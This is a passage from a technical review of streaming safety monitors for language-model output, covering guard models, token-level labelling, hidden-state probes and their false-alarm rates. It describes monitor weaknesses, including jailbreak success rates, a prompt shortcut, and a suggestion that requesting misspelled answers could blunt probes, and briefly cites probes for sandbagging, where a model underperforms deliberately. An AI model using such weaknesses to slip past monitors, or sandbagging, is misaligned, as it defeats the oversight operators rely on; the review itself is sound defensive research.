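*SketchSSM* (Kwon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full matrices and builds a small sketch for reading from them. Building the sketch makes the steps that update the full matrices take 20.3% to 27.1% longer. Between those steps, the model reads only the sketch, and total traffic to and from the recurrent states falls by a factor of about ten.

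These systems show that frequent small decompositions and sketch updates can fit into generation. Their speed gains would not carry over to a monitor, because they come from replacing work the model already does, while a monitor's sketch would add work. Jiang and colleagues' timing test also used smaller matrices, with 80 rows and 128 columns each, and 2,016 of them per request. A gate that watches one layer would have a single buffer per response, with 100 rows and 4,096 columns.

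## Training a guard model to judge unfinished responses

Exact updates and sketches can let a gate compute an audit's score on a prefix, but that score may still be a poor judgment of unfinished text. Developers of guard models address this problem by changing the training examples and labels so that the model learns how much a prefix reveals. Because these guards read text, an operator can also use them with a model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

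### Guards trained on finished text

If a guard is trained only on complete responses, none of its training examples stop mid-sentence. It may rely on text that an unfinished response doesn't contain yet, such as a refusal that follows a restatement of the request.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on FineHarm, their dataset with word-level labels. They trained four models on complete responses and ran each one on every prefix. They counted a response as harmful once k of its prefixes were judged harmful, and picked the best k from 1 to 10 on validation data. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. The last column gives the scores for their own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor.

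| Base model | Trained and tested on finished text | Same guard on prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

In Li and colleagues' results, false alarms are a bigger problem than stopping harmful answers late, which was their main concern about such guards. On prefixes, the Qwen2.5-7B guard caught 98.4% of harmful responses but also stopped 36.8% of benign ones, compared with 6.7% when it read finished text.

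Repeated checks explain some of these false alarms, but the request may explain many others. In FineHarm, 98.8% of harmful responses and 37.5% of benign ones answer harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would therefore have almost exactly the same error rates as the Qwen2.5-7B guard. That guard may have reacted to the prompt or, if it saw only the response, to openings that repeat the request. The smaller guards raised fewer false alarms, so the match could be partly coincidence.

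### Copying the final label to every token

The simplest remedy is to train on prefixes and give each one the label of its finished response. In the pesticide answer, where the harm begins at token 180, this marks the 179 harmless tokens before it as unsafe, including the caveat about safe handling. *Predict, Don't React* points out that even openings such as "I" or "The" become unsafe examples whenever the rest of the response is harmful.

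Copied labels teach the guard to forecast the final verdict. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, pushes the score of a prefix towards the unsafe share of the training responses that begin with it. If 100 training responses begin with "There are several" and 40 of them are unsafe, the score that minimizes the loss for that opening is 0.4.

That forecast has two weaknesses. It reflects the training data, which usually contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. For example, about 30% of the responses in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0 are unsafe. Also, a prefix of more than a few words rarely occurs twice, so training gives the guard a single label of 0 or 1 for a prefix whose true risk may be 0.3. The prompt is often the best clue to that label, so the guard tends to learn to rely on it.

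*Predict, Don't React* and Lenin and colleagues both say that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which score every token of a response, use copied labels. The classifiers' weights are not public, so outside researchers can't easily test how much these weaknesses affect them.

Four other systems use different labels. In the pesticide answer, they would label tokens roughly as follows:

| Training label | Token 100 | Token 200 |
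|---|---|---|
| Copied final label | unsafe | unsafe |
| Streaming Content Monitor | safe | unsafe if it belongs to a noun, verb or adjective, otherwise safe |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | safe | unsafe |
| StreamGuard | the average harm of likely continuations, perhaps 0.1 | close to 1 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | safe | unsafe |

### Labels for individual words

To build FineHarm, Li and colleagues began with about 43,600 responses. Most came from an existing dataset, and a model without safety training wrote additional harmful ones. Another language model labelled every sentence, and the researchers kept only those responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole response. This left 12,837 harmful and 16,245 benign responses. In each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words, such as "the" and "with", as benign.

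The rule is crude because a harmful sentence can contain many harmless nouns. Li and colleagues chose it after two alternatives gave worse labels. One compared each word's probability under models with and without safety training, and the other used a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

The Streaming Content Monitor trains on these word labels and on the label of the whole response. A third term in the loss keeps the two kinds of prediction consistent. If r is the predicted chance that the response is harmful and m is the highest score of any token, the term is

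−log(1 − r + r·m).

With r = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The term penalises the model for rating a response harmful without marking any token harmful. It hardly penalises the opposite mistake, marking a token harmful in a response rated benign, so the model has to learn to avoid that mistake from the word labels. Removing the term lowered macro F1 by 5.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor and by about one point for the other two sizes.

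In use, the monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 increases precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The monitor nearly matches the finished-text guard at the two smaller model sizes. At the largest size it scores 4.7 points higher, but the finished-text guard was unusually weak at that size, scoring 5.4 points below the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

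On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, counted from the start rather than from the onset. The test responses share their sources and labeling rule with the training responses, so the high scores may not carry over to other text.

### Sampling what could come next

To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, its developers first had to find the onset in each unsafe response. In the method Lenin and colleagues describe, a language model writes several continuations from every prefix, and the offline version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, judges them. The earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe becomes the candidate onset, and another language model checks it. Tokens before the onset count as safe, and the rest count as unsafe or "controversial".

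The "controversial" label is for content that some policies allow and others forbid. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The extra check on the onset matters because a prefix ending in "the first step in making the compound is" contains no instructions yet, although most continuations would supply them.

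StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, has no onset labels. Its training target is the forecast itself:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[J(x, y₁…yₜ, continuation)].

Here x is the prompt, y₁…yₜ is the prefix, and J is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the completed response. E is the average over possible continuations. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers sampled 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, and averaged the scores from Qwen3Guard-8B. If four of the 16 are clearly unsafe and the others clearly safe, the target is 0.25. The complete response keeps its original label.

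Averaging makes the target much less noisy than a copied label. If a prefix has a true risk of 0.3, a single 0-or-1 outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of 16 outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.11. A harmless opening also gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when the response in the training data later becomes harmful.

The targets belong to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, so developers can reuse them with a model that splits text into tokens differently. A one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on targets built for Llama had an average F1 of 81.3 on responses, slightly above the 80.2 of the Llama model of the same size. The guard also needs few labelled positions. Labelling the first token and then every eighth one gave the 8-billion-parameter guard the same average F1 as the denser standard schedule.

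### Predicting the rest after an alarm

StreamGuard needs sampled continuations only during training. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction step while the monitored model is writing. A retrained Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B checks every token. When it flags one, a second copy with extra trained weights summarises what will probably come next, reasons about the prefix and the summary together, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

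To create training examples for the second copy, the researchers cut responses at random points and had GPT-4o write the summary and the reasoning. They discarded examples whose summary didn't fit the real continuation or whose reasoning contradicted the known label.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the monitored model. Over-refusal is the rate at which harmless but sensitive requests end in a refusal or a block, averaged over four test sets. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak.

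| Guard | Over-refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Retrained guard, without the second check | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Full FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second check accounts for all of the drop in over-refusal. It can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch attacks that the first guard misses, and here it let slightly more attacks succeed.

The fall in attack success comes from retraining the first guard. Wang and colleagues credit a method that adds safety-related information from the reasoning examples, but their formula leaves little room for this. Let g be the gradient from ordinary token-labelled safety data, meaning the direction in which a training step moves the model's weights, and let q be the gradient from the reasoning examples. The method keeps only the part of q that lies along g. With the paper's settings, and leaving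 out a tiny constant, the combined gradient is

g + cg = (1 + c)g, where c = (q·g)/|g|².

The reasoning examples can therefore make a step longer or shorter, or occasionally reverse it, but they can't add a new direction. Most of the improvement may come from further training on the safety data, which the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B labeled. Training a guard on those data alone would test this. The paper's comparison appears to leave out the retraining altogether, since attack success returns to 17.1%.

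FreoStream's second check can also delay a correct alarm. The monitored model continues to write while the second copy reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. Neither over-refusal nor attack success measures how much unsafe text a user could see in the meantime.

### How much accuracy streaming costs

Qwen3Guard offers the closest like-for-like comparison, because its offline and streaming versions come from the same developers, model family and pool of training data. These are average F1 scores on six public benchmarks of responses, in strict mode:

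| Guard | Finished responses | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard-8B | – | 81.9 |

Qwen3Guard scores between 2.5 and 3.2 points lower when streaming than offline, a loss its developers call modest. At 8 billion parameters, F1 falls by only 0.7 points on BeaverTails, but by 5.9 on SafeRLHF and 4.6 on XSTest, a set of answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Unfinished text may not be the only cause, because the offline version writes out its verdict, while the streaming version uses a small classifier at each token.

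StreamGuard closes about half of the gap at 8 billion parameters. It is built on Llama 3 rather than Qwen3, so its lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream may not come entirely from the forecasting targets.

*Predict, Don't React* also reports a timing test on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators marked the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. StreamGuard-8B was on time for 92.6% of the responses, was late for 2.5%, and raised no alarm for 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B was on time for 89.9%.

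These figures provide little evidence about how well a guard detects harm that starts late. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so the harm starts later in only about 73. The test also contains no safe responses and doesn't penalise early alarms, so a guard that flagged every response at its first token would be on time in every case, and one that judged only the prompt could do very well.

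In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers rewarded early alarms by training StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 continuation scores instead of the average. It was then on time for 95.1% of the responses, but its average F1 fell from 81.9 to 79.0, and the share of safe XSTest responses that it flagged rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

How often the guard is on time also depends on which models write the continuations. It was on time for 93.8% of the responses with Llama 3 8B alone and 85.9% with Qwen2.5 7B alone. StreamGuard's forecasts therefore depend partly on how those models tend to continue a text, and the model that an operator monitors may behave differently, for instance because it is easier to jailbreak.

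### The prompt shortcut

Lenin and colleagues tested whether a streaming guard used the response in its judgments. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, which they call the base guard, has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on 478,532 responses. Its labels mark each token as safe before the onset and unsafe from the onset onwards, and tokens close to a late onset count five times as much in the loss. But only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in its training data have a late onset. For the rest, the token labels are the same as if the response's final label had been copied to every token.

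For the test, the researchers generated 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. One becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe, so a guard can tell them apart only by reading them. The base guard gave these results:

| Response flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

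Lenin and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the guard was judging the prompt, since they think a guard that judged the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. This inference is weak, because a guard that judged the responses perfectly would never get a pair backwards either. A guard that ignored the responses couldn't separate any pair, so the 46 correct pairs suggest that this guard used them to some extent.

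Other results support the researchers' conclusion better. The guard gave the same verdict on both responses in 86% of pairs. On the unsafe responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset. On the public benchmarks, 37.4% of an intermediate version's false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, when this version had read almost nothing except the prompt, its score was 0.59 for safe responses that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those that it let pass.

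The shortcut makes the guard interrupt safe answers to alarming questions and miss harm that develops in answers to ordinary ones. The published results cover only the company's own guards, so they don't show how StreamGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream would perform on the same pairs. StreamGuard's training data have a similar weakness, since every unsafe response in them answers an unsafe prompt.

### Building late onsets into the data

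Two early attempts to correct the guard failed. In the first, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.

The second attempt used matched pairs, but different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses. Accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, yet average F1 on the public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. A high score on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence that a guard judges responses by their content, at least when the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

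The same model wrote both responses in each pair of the final corrective set. The set has 106,043 responses. About half are unsafe, and in 51.2% of those the harm starts late. The researchers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. An independent judge checked both labels in every pair.

They then trained a copy of the base guard on this set and averaged its weights equally with those of the original. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 for the base guard to 83.6 for the released one, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

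The averaging step was essential to the benchmark score. In an early round, the copy trained on corrective data had a mean score of 69.1 on its own, below the base guard. Retraining from scratch on all the data gave 70.7. According to Lenin and colleagues, the corrective copy relied less on the prompt, but its scores for safe and unsafe responses were too close together for a single threshold to separate them well.

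Averaging also lost much of what the guard had learned about late harm from the corrective data. In a test of different mixing weights, the equal average had an F1 of 81.0 and a recall of 47.6% on late-onset harm, while the corrective copy alone had an F1 of 76.3 and a recall of 72.6%. An operator who cares most about answers that turn harmful midway might prefer the corrective copy despite its lower F1. The researchers' account gives no matched-pair accuracy for the released guard, so the rise to 83.6 doesn't show how much of the shortcut they removed.

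### Does HaloGuard match offline guards?

HaloGuard 2.0's average of 83.63 is practically the same as the 83.57 of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which reads the whole response and has ten times as many parameters. The equality holds only on average:

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 2.0 (streaming) | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (offline) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 81.7 | 70.5 |
| BeaverTails | 83.0 | 86.6 |
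| XSTest | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 71.9 | 78.9 |

The streaming guard does much better on two benchmarks and worse on the other four. On WildGuardTest it misses 30.1% of the harmful responses, slightly more than the base guard.

The evidence comes from a report by Astroware AI, the company that makes the guard, and the evaluation favoured its product in two ways. First, the researchers chose the two thresholds of the guard's alarm rule on the same benchmarks they used to test it. To estimate the effect, they split each benchmark in half, chose the thresholds on one half and measured F1 on the other. The average F1 was 83.3, so this advantage seems small.

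The second advantage is harder to measure. The researchers collected the guard's errors on all six benchmarks, sorted the genuine ones into types and generated training data to correct them. They excluded copies and near-copies of benchmark responses, but the guard still received extra training on the kinds of cases that the benchmarks contain. Splitting the benchmarks afterwards doesn't remove this advantage, because errors from both halves could have influenced the training data. The competing scores come from earlier publications, and nothing suggests that those guards received similar training for these benchmarks. A fair test of parity would need a benchmark that the researchers did not use to develop the guard.

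Even a fair F1 score would reveal little about timing, as the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 shows. Its data contain no onset labels outside English, so in the other 16 languages it learned to treat every unsafe response as unsafe from the first token. It still averages an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best offline guard scored on the same labels, although here too the company used errors on the test set to design the corrective data.

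## Probes on the generating model's own hidden states

A probe reads hidden states that the generating model has already computed, so unlike a guard model, it does not need a second pass over the text. Developers usually run a slower judge, such as a guard model or a large language model, over finished responses and train the probe to reproduce its verdicts. Once trained, the probe can run without the judge. Designs differ in how much of the earlier response the probe uses and in how one verdict per response is turned into a training target for every token.

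### One token at a time

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the current hidden state and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

pₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b).

A probe that reads only the current hidden state hₜ stores nothing between tokens, but it still has some access to earlier text because attention has already mixed that text into hₜ. Shu and colleagues train similar probes on token-level scores. They report that a probe at one middle layer reproduces most decisions of a strong guard model, and they describe it as a surrogate optimised for latency rather than accuracy. The scores can be pooled over a finished response or compared with a threshold at every token. The probe's linear part also defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and an operator can steer the model by shifting its hidden states along that direction.

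Agreement with a guard doesn't determine the false-positive rate, since the disagreements could all be false alarms or all be misses. Single-token probes have also done poorly in some tests. In an experiment reported in *Kelp*, one had an F1 of only 24.1 when its score at the last token decided the verdict. Harmful answers often end with a harmless remark, which may partly explain the low score.

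### A memory that runs along the response

Kelp compresses each hidden state from one layer and uses it to update a stored vector s:

sₜ = (1 − z)sₜ₋₁ + z·cₜ.

The candidate cₜ combines the new token with part of the old memory. The weight z, which also depends on the token, ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how far each coordinate of the memory moves toward its candidate value. If a coordinate is 0.2 and its candidate is 0.9, z = 0.1 moves it to 0.27 and z = 0.8 moves it to 0.76. An exponential average works the same way with a fixed weight. Kelp can learn to keep its memory almost unchanged through filler words and to update it quickly at a strong sign of harm. The memory's starting value comes from a summary of the prompt. An extrapolation step is meant to anticipate rising risk, but in use it adds only 1/2048 of the latest change, so it can have little effect.

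Kelp's training data have one label per response. The loss applies that label to the last ten tokens, marks the first ten as benign in every response, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Two penalties discourage changes in the score, particularly decreases. In the pesticide answer, a given rise in the score incurs the same penalties at token 60 as at token 400. The loss therefore doesn't train the probe to identify where harm begins, and it trains the probe to score the first ten tokens as benign even when the harm starts immediately.

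To test Kelp, its developers built StreamGuardBench, a set of 268,000 responses that ten open models wrote to prompts from four safety datasets. Kimi-K2, another language model, supplied most of the labels. These are the F1 scores for Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from WildGuard:

| Probe | Verdict at the last token | Alarm at any token |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token classifier | 24.1 | 49.8 |
| With the recurrent memory | 84.3 | 50.9 |
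| With the new loss | 66.7 | 41.2 |
| With both (Kelp) | 84.6 | 83.3 |

On these prompts, the probe classified finished responses well with the memory alone, but it also needed the new loss to work well as a gate. On the S-Eval prompts, though, the memory alone gave a streaming F1 of 90.1, compared with 92.5 for the full version.

The false-positive rate follows from other figures in the paper. Harmful responses make up 16.5% of the WildGuard test responses. When Kelp replaces every flagged response with a refusal, 3.1% of all responses are still harmful if it checks only the last token, and 2.0% if a flag on any token counts, as in a gate. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that Kelp flags about 2.1% of safe responses at the last token and 4.5% as a gate. For the version with the memory but not the new loss, the gate's false-positive rate must lie between 22% and 38%.

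### Movement towards harmful regions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use geometry instead of a trained classifier. They collected hidden states from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions at eight layers, and estimated each group's centre and spread. For every generated token, the monitor computes

r = (squared distance from the benign centre) − (squared distance from the malicious centre).

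Both are Mahalanobis distances, like the one in LatentAudit. A one-dimensional example has unit variances, a benign centre at 0 and a malicious centre at 4. A state at 1 then scores 1 − 9 = −8, and a state at 3 scores 9 − 1 = 8.

The monitor averages r over the last eight tokens after trimming outliers, averages the result over the layers, and adds it to an exponential average. It raises an alarm after three consecutive values at or above the threshold. Generation then pauses while a language model, which in the tests was the monitored model itself, reads the prompt and partial response and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the score resets and generation continues.

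Liu and colleagues chose to monitor the response because jailbreak prompts can look benign in hidden-state space, while the resulting answers drift towards the malicious region. On average, Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold, but Vicuna-7B crossed it almost immediately. A late crossing may mean that the harm began late, or that the monitor was slow to detect it.

The test covered twelve kinds of jailbreak on four models, with 100 harmful requests. TrajGuard had an average defence rate of 95% and a false-positive rate below 1.5%. The test used 450 harmless prompts, 250 of which merely sound dangerous, so that rate means fewer than seven false alarms. It includes the second check, so the distance-based gate alone probably raises more. The defence rate apparently also counts attacks that the model would have refused without a monitor. Two of the competing guards, Llama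 Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, screened only the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether TrajGuard outperforms a guard that reads the response.

### Layers and time together

Kelp reads one layer and TrajGuard reads a fixed set of eight. In *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the probe selects four layers for each token, based on the prompt and the text so far. One recurrent network combines the hidden states from these layers in order of depth. A second carries a memory from token to token and produces the score.

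The training targets come from the probe's own earlier scores. In the first pass over the data, every token of a harmful response has the target 1. In later passes, the target at token t is

qₜ = β + (1 − β)Cₜ,

where Cₜ is the share of the score's total rise that had occurred by token t in the previous pass. The weight β falls from 1 to 0 over the five passes. Suppose the previous score for the pesticide answer rose by 0.1 before token 180 and by 0.7 after it. Then C₁₇₉ is 0.125, and the target there is 0.34 with β = 0.25 and 0.125 with β = 0. No outside label confirms the onset. If the first pass taught the probe to react to a harmless opening, later targets could preserve that mistake.

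The method nevertheless reduced false alarms considerably. On the S-Eval part of StreamGuardBench, with 467 safe and 533 unsafe test responses, the targets made this difference:

| Training targets | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Final label copied to every token | 137 (29.3%) | 10 (1.9%) |
| Refined after each pass | 38 (8.1%) | 31 (5.8%) |

Both rows use a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold might also have reduced the false alarms from copied labels, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of refinement.

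As with Kelp, memory and training targets improved different aspects of performance. In a separate comparison on the same data, adding the recurrent networks raised F1 at the last token from 88.1 to 92.8, but raised F1 only from 86.1 to 87.5 when an alarm at any token counted. Refining the targets then raised this any-token F1 to 93.6. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that neither score measures whether the alarm comes near the onset.

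ADTGuard's lead over Kelp is also smaller than it looks. On the WildGuard part of the benchmark, Wei and colleagues report a streaming F1 of 85.9 for ADTGuard and 60.1 for Kelp, but Kelp's developers report 83.3 for Kelp. Wei and colleagues reran Kelp on hidden states from Qwen3-8B Base, which has no instruction tuning, rather than from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B that wrote the responses.

### An offline audit run on every prefix

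Wei and colleagues also tested almost exactly the conversion that the four premises concern. SIREN, an offline detector, averages hidden states over the prompt and the response at every layer, keeps the coordinates that best predict harm, and passes them to a small classifier. Because a mean has an exact incremental update, premise 3 is no obstacle. The researchers kept the trained detector and its threshold, and applied them to each prefix. These are the F1 scores with Qwen3-8B Base:

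| Test data | SIREN, finished response | SIREN, every prefix | ADTGuard, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuardBench, S-Eval prompts | 92.2 | 79.8 | 93.6 |
| StreamGuardBench, WildGuard prompts | 78.9 | 55.9 | 85.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 86.8 |
| BeaverTails | 87.0 | 83.0 | 87.4 |
| WildGuard, original responses | 71.9 | 60.1 | 73.9 |

Running an unchanged audit on every prefix can only add alarms, so the drops in score come from extra false alarms. The scores in the second row imply that SIREN wrongly flagged at most 11% of safe responses when used as an audit and between 13% and 31% when used as a gate. The prompt may be partly responsible for this increase. At the first response token, the average covers almost nothing but the prompt, so the start of a refusal can resemble the harmful request before it.

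The size of the loss is hard to predict. With Llama 3.1 8B, SIREN lost half a point on the S-Eval prompts but more than 31 points on the WildGuard prompts. F1 also understates false alarms when most responses are unsafe, as in BeaverTails.

This experiment is strong evidence for premises 2 and 4 because accuracy still falls when the problem of computation is removed. It cannot separate the effects of the two premises, since an extra alarm may come from ambiguous text, repeated decisions, or both.

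### Anticipating implicit harm

*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe for harm that a polite or supportive tone may conceal, such as dangerous medical advice. It compresses the hidden state from the eighth layer from the end to 128 numbers and combines three linear scores:

- **Hazard** estimates whether harm will begin within the next H tokens. If H were 20, tokens 160 to 180 of the pesticide answer would be positive examples.
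- **Support** recognises safe or calming continuations and lowers the total, so that emotional language alone is less likely to raise an alarm.
- **Drift** compares the current state with a summary of the prompt. Its training uses safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and the loss pushes the unsafe answer's score above the safe one's.

The onset labels come from Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset, and the paired answers come from an Anthropic dataset. An exponential average gives the newest token 30% of the weight. The three scores together have only 387 trained parameters.

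With Qwen3-8B's hidden states, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of unsafe dialogues, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. On a set of harmful advice, the AUROCs were 0.858 and 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap on both sets. These results also provide little evidence about anticipation, because they use the score at the end of the response, where all tokens more than ten back together have less than 3% of the total weight.

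A second test measured alarms during generation. The developers chose the threshold that caught the most harm in calibration data while flagging at most 10% of safe cases. Within 64 tokens, the probe raised an alarm on 64.4% of the harmful requests from HarmBench with Qwen3-8B and 46.6% with a Gemma model. The 10% limit applies to the calibration data, so the false-positive rate on other text could be higher. The alarm rates also don't measure recall, because the model may have refused some of the requests, and an alarm during a refusal apparently counts the same as one during a harmful answer.

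### Token-level risk in a guard for finished text

NExT-Guard (Fang et al.) turns a guard for finished text into a per-token gate without using token labels, which makes it the strongest objection to the claim that conversion is difficult. It reads the hidden states of that guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, rather than those of the generating model.

It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state h as a long list of features v, most of them zero:

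v = σ(W_enc(h − b)), h ≈ W_dec v + b.

Here σ is a nonlinear function that can set features to zero. Training makes the second formula recover h as accurately as possible from only a few active features. Each feature may then correspond to a recognisable topic, such as violence or planning a crime.

To find useful features, Fang and colleagues take each feature's highest value in every labelled response and compare the safe and unsafe groups:

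weight = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation).

A feature with means of 2.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5 has a weight of 1. The gate uses these weights in the sum it monitors at each token.

The researchers also tested timing on 300 responses in which people had marked the harmful tokens. The distribution of NExT-Guard's alarm positions was similar to that of the marked onsets, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop earlier. This is encouraging, but similar distributions don't mean that the alarm and the onset coincide in each response. The test also used responses chosen because the harm was easy to locate.

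Premise 1 does not apply to NExT-Guard, because its score uses only the current hidden state, which already exists at that token. Premise 3 does not apply either, since the guard can process each new token once. Premise 2 still applies, because in an answer that quotes a racist statement and then rebuts it, the quotation would presumably activate the harmful features before the rebuttal arrives.

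The threshold also needs recalibrating, because a response's features may peak at different tokens. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1. One reaches 0.8 at token 10 and the other reaches 0.7 at token 200, and both are otherwise zero. The pooled features add up to 1.5, but the gate's score never exceeds 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the audit would flag the response but the gate would let it pass.

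An operator must also choose the layer, the number of features, the labelled responses and the alarm rule. Requiring several high scores in a row, as TrajGuard does, would give a different false-alarm rate and delay from stopping at the first high score. The main results are F1 scores, which don't show the false-positive rate. "Training-free" is also an overstatement, because the paper's introduction describes using published autoencoders but the experimental setup mentions training one on the guard.

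### Access, retraining and the teacher's errors

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which a company can't access through an ordinary text interface, so only the provider or someone else who runs the model's weights can add one.

Moving a probe to another model usually requires retraining it because the new model's hidden states have a different structure. Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for every combination of model and dataset. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that accept images, has separate thresholds for each trained guard, for prompts and responses, and for inputs with and without images. Kelp's developers tried to avoid collecting new training responses by using those of other models. For Qwen3-8B, responses from the related Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as its own, while those from Llama 3.1 8B worked notably worse. Mixing responses from several models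 narrowed the gap. The hidden states still came from the target model, so this approach reduces data collection but still requires training for each model.

A probe trained on a guard model's labels can also learn the guard's mistakes. If the guard is wrong on 10% of responses and the probe disagrees with it on 8%, the probe's own error rate can be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Only labels from a more reliable source can narrow that range. Tests also need harmless text that comes before harmful text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether a monitor avoids flagging these benign prefixes and detects where the harm begins.

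Probes on hidden states may detect less that isn't already in the text than their use suggests. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. These behaviours differ from writing harmful instructions, where the text itself is harmful.

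### Ordinary typos

A probe that reads one token can also fail because of a small change in spelling. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and measured how the hidden states changed in three models. At the mistyped token, the state turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length barely changed. For comparison, the states of different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average in one of the models. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

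They then tested a linear probe that reads the last token of a user's prompt to detect malicious requests. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in clean text and 85.4% after an average of 3.3 small edits to spelling, capitals and punctuation. AUROC barely reflected this drop in detection, falling only from 0.998 to 0.993. Unfamiliar data lowered AUROC more. When the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs, even without typos.

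Pooling should soften the effect of an isolated typo. A turn of 50 degrees moves a hidden state by about 85% of its length, but if only one of 16 tokens changes, their mean moves by about 5%. The researchers confirmed this for prompts, as the full comparison in Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* shows. The figures are changes in the share of malicious prompts caught, in percentage points:

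| States read by the probe | A few edits, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of learned features over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling nearly removes the damage from a few typos but helps much less when typos appear throughout the text. With one form of averaging, the probe performed far worse than when it read a single token.

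The experiment covers prompts, so applying its results to a per-token gate is an inference. Language models rarely mistype, and the direct effect of a user's last typo should mostly have faded after the first few response tokens. But an attacker could ask for an answer full of misspellings, and pooling would then probably help only partly. If a response contains an isolated typo, TrajGuard's trimmed average may discard the affected token, while AERIC gives it 30% of the weight when it arrives.

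David and colleagues found a better remedy for prompts. They add a fixed 30-token sentence after the user's message, read the model's hidden state at the end of it, and remove the sentence before the model answers. The probe then catches 98.7% of malicious prompts with typos. A gate could use the same method during a response, but it would have to process 30 extra tokens at every check.

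## False alarms when a decision is made at every token

Premise 4 is that a threshold set for one decision per response fails when a gate applies it at every token. Basic arithmetic supports this, but the size of the effect depends on whether false alarms cluster in a few responses or spread across many.

### From a per-token rate to a per-response rate

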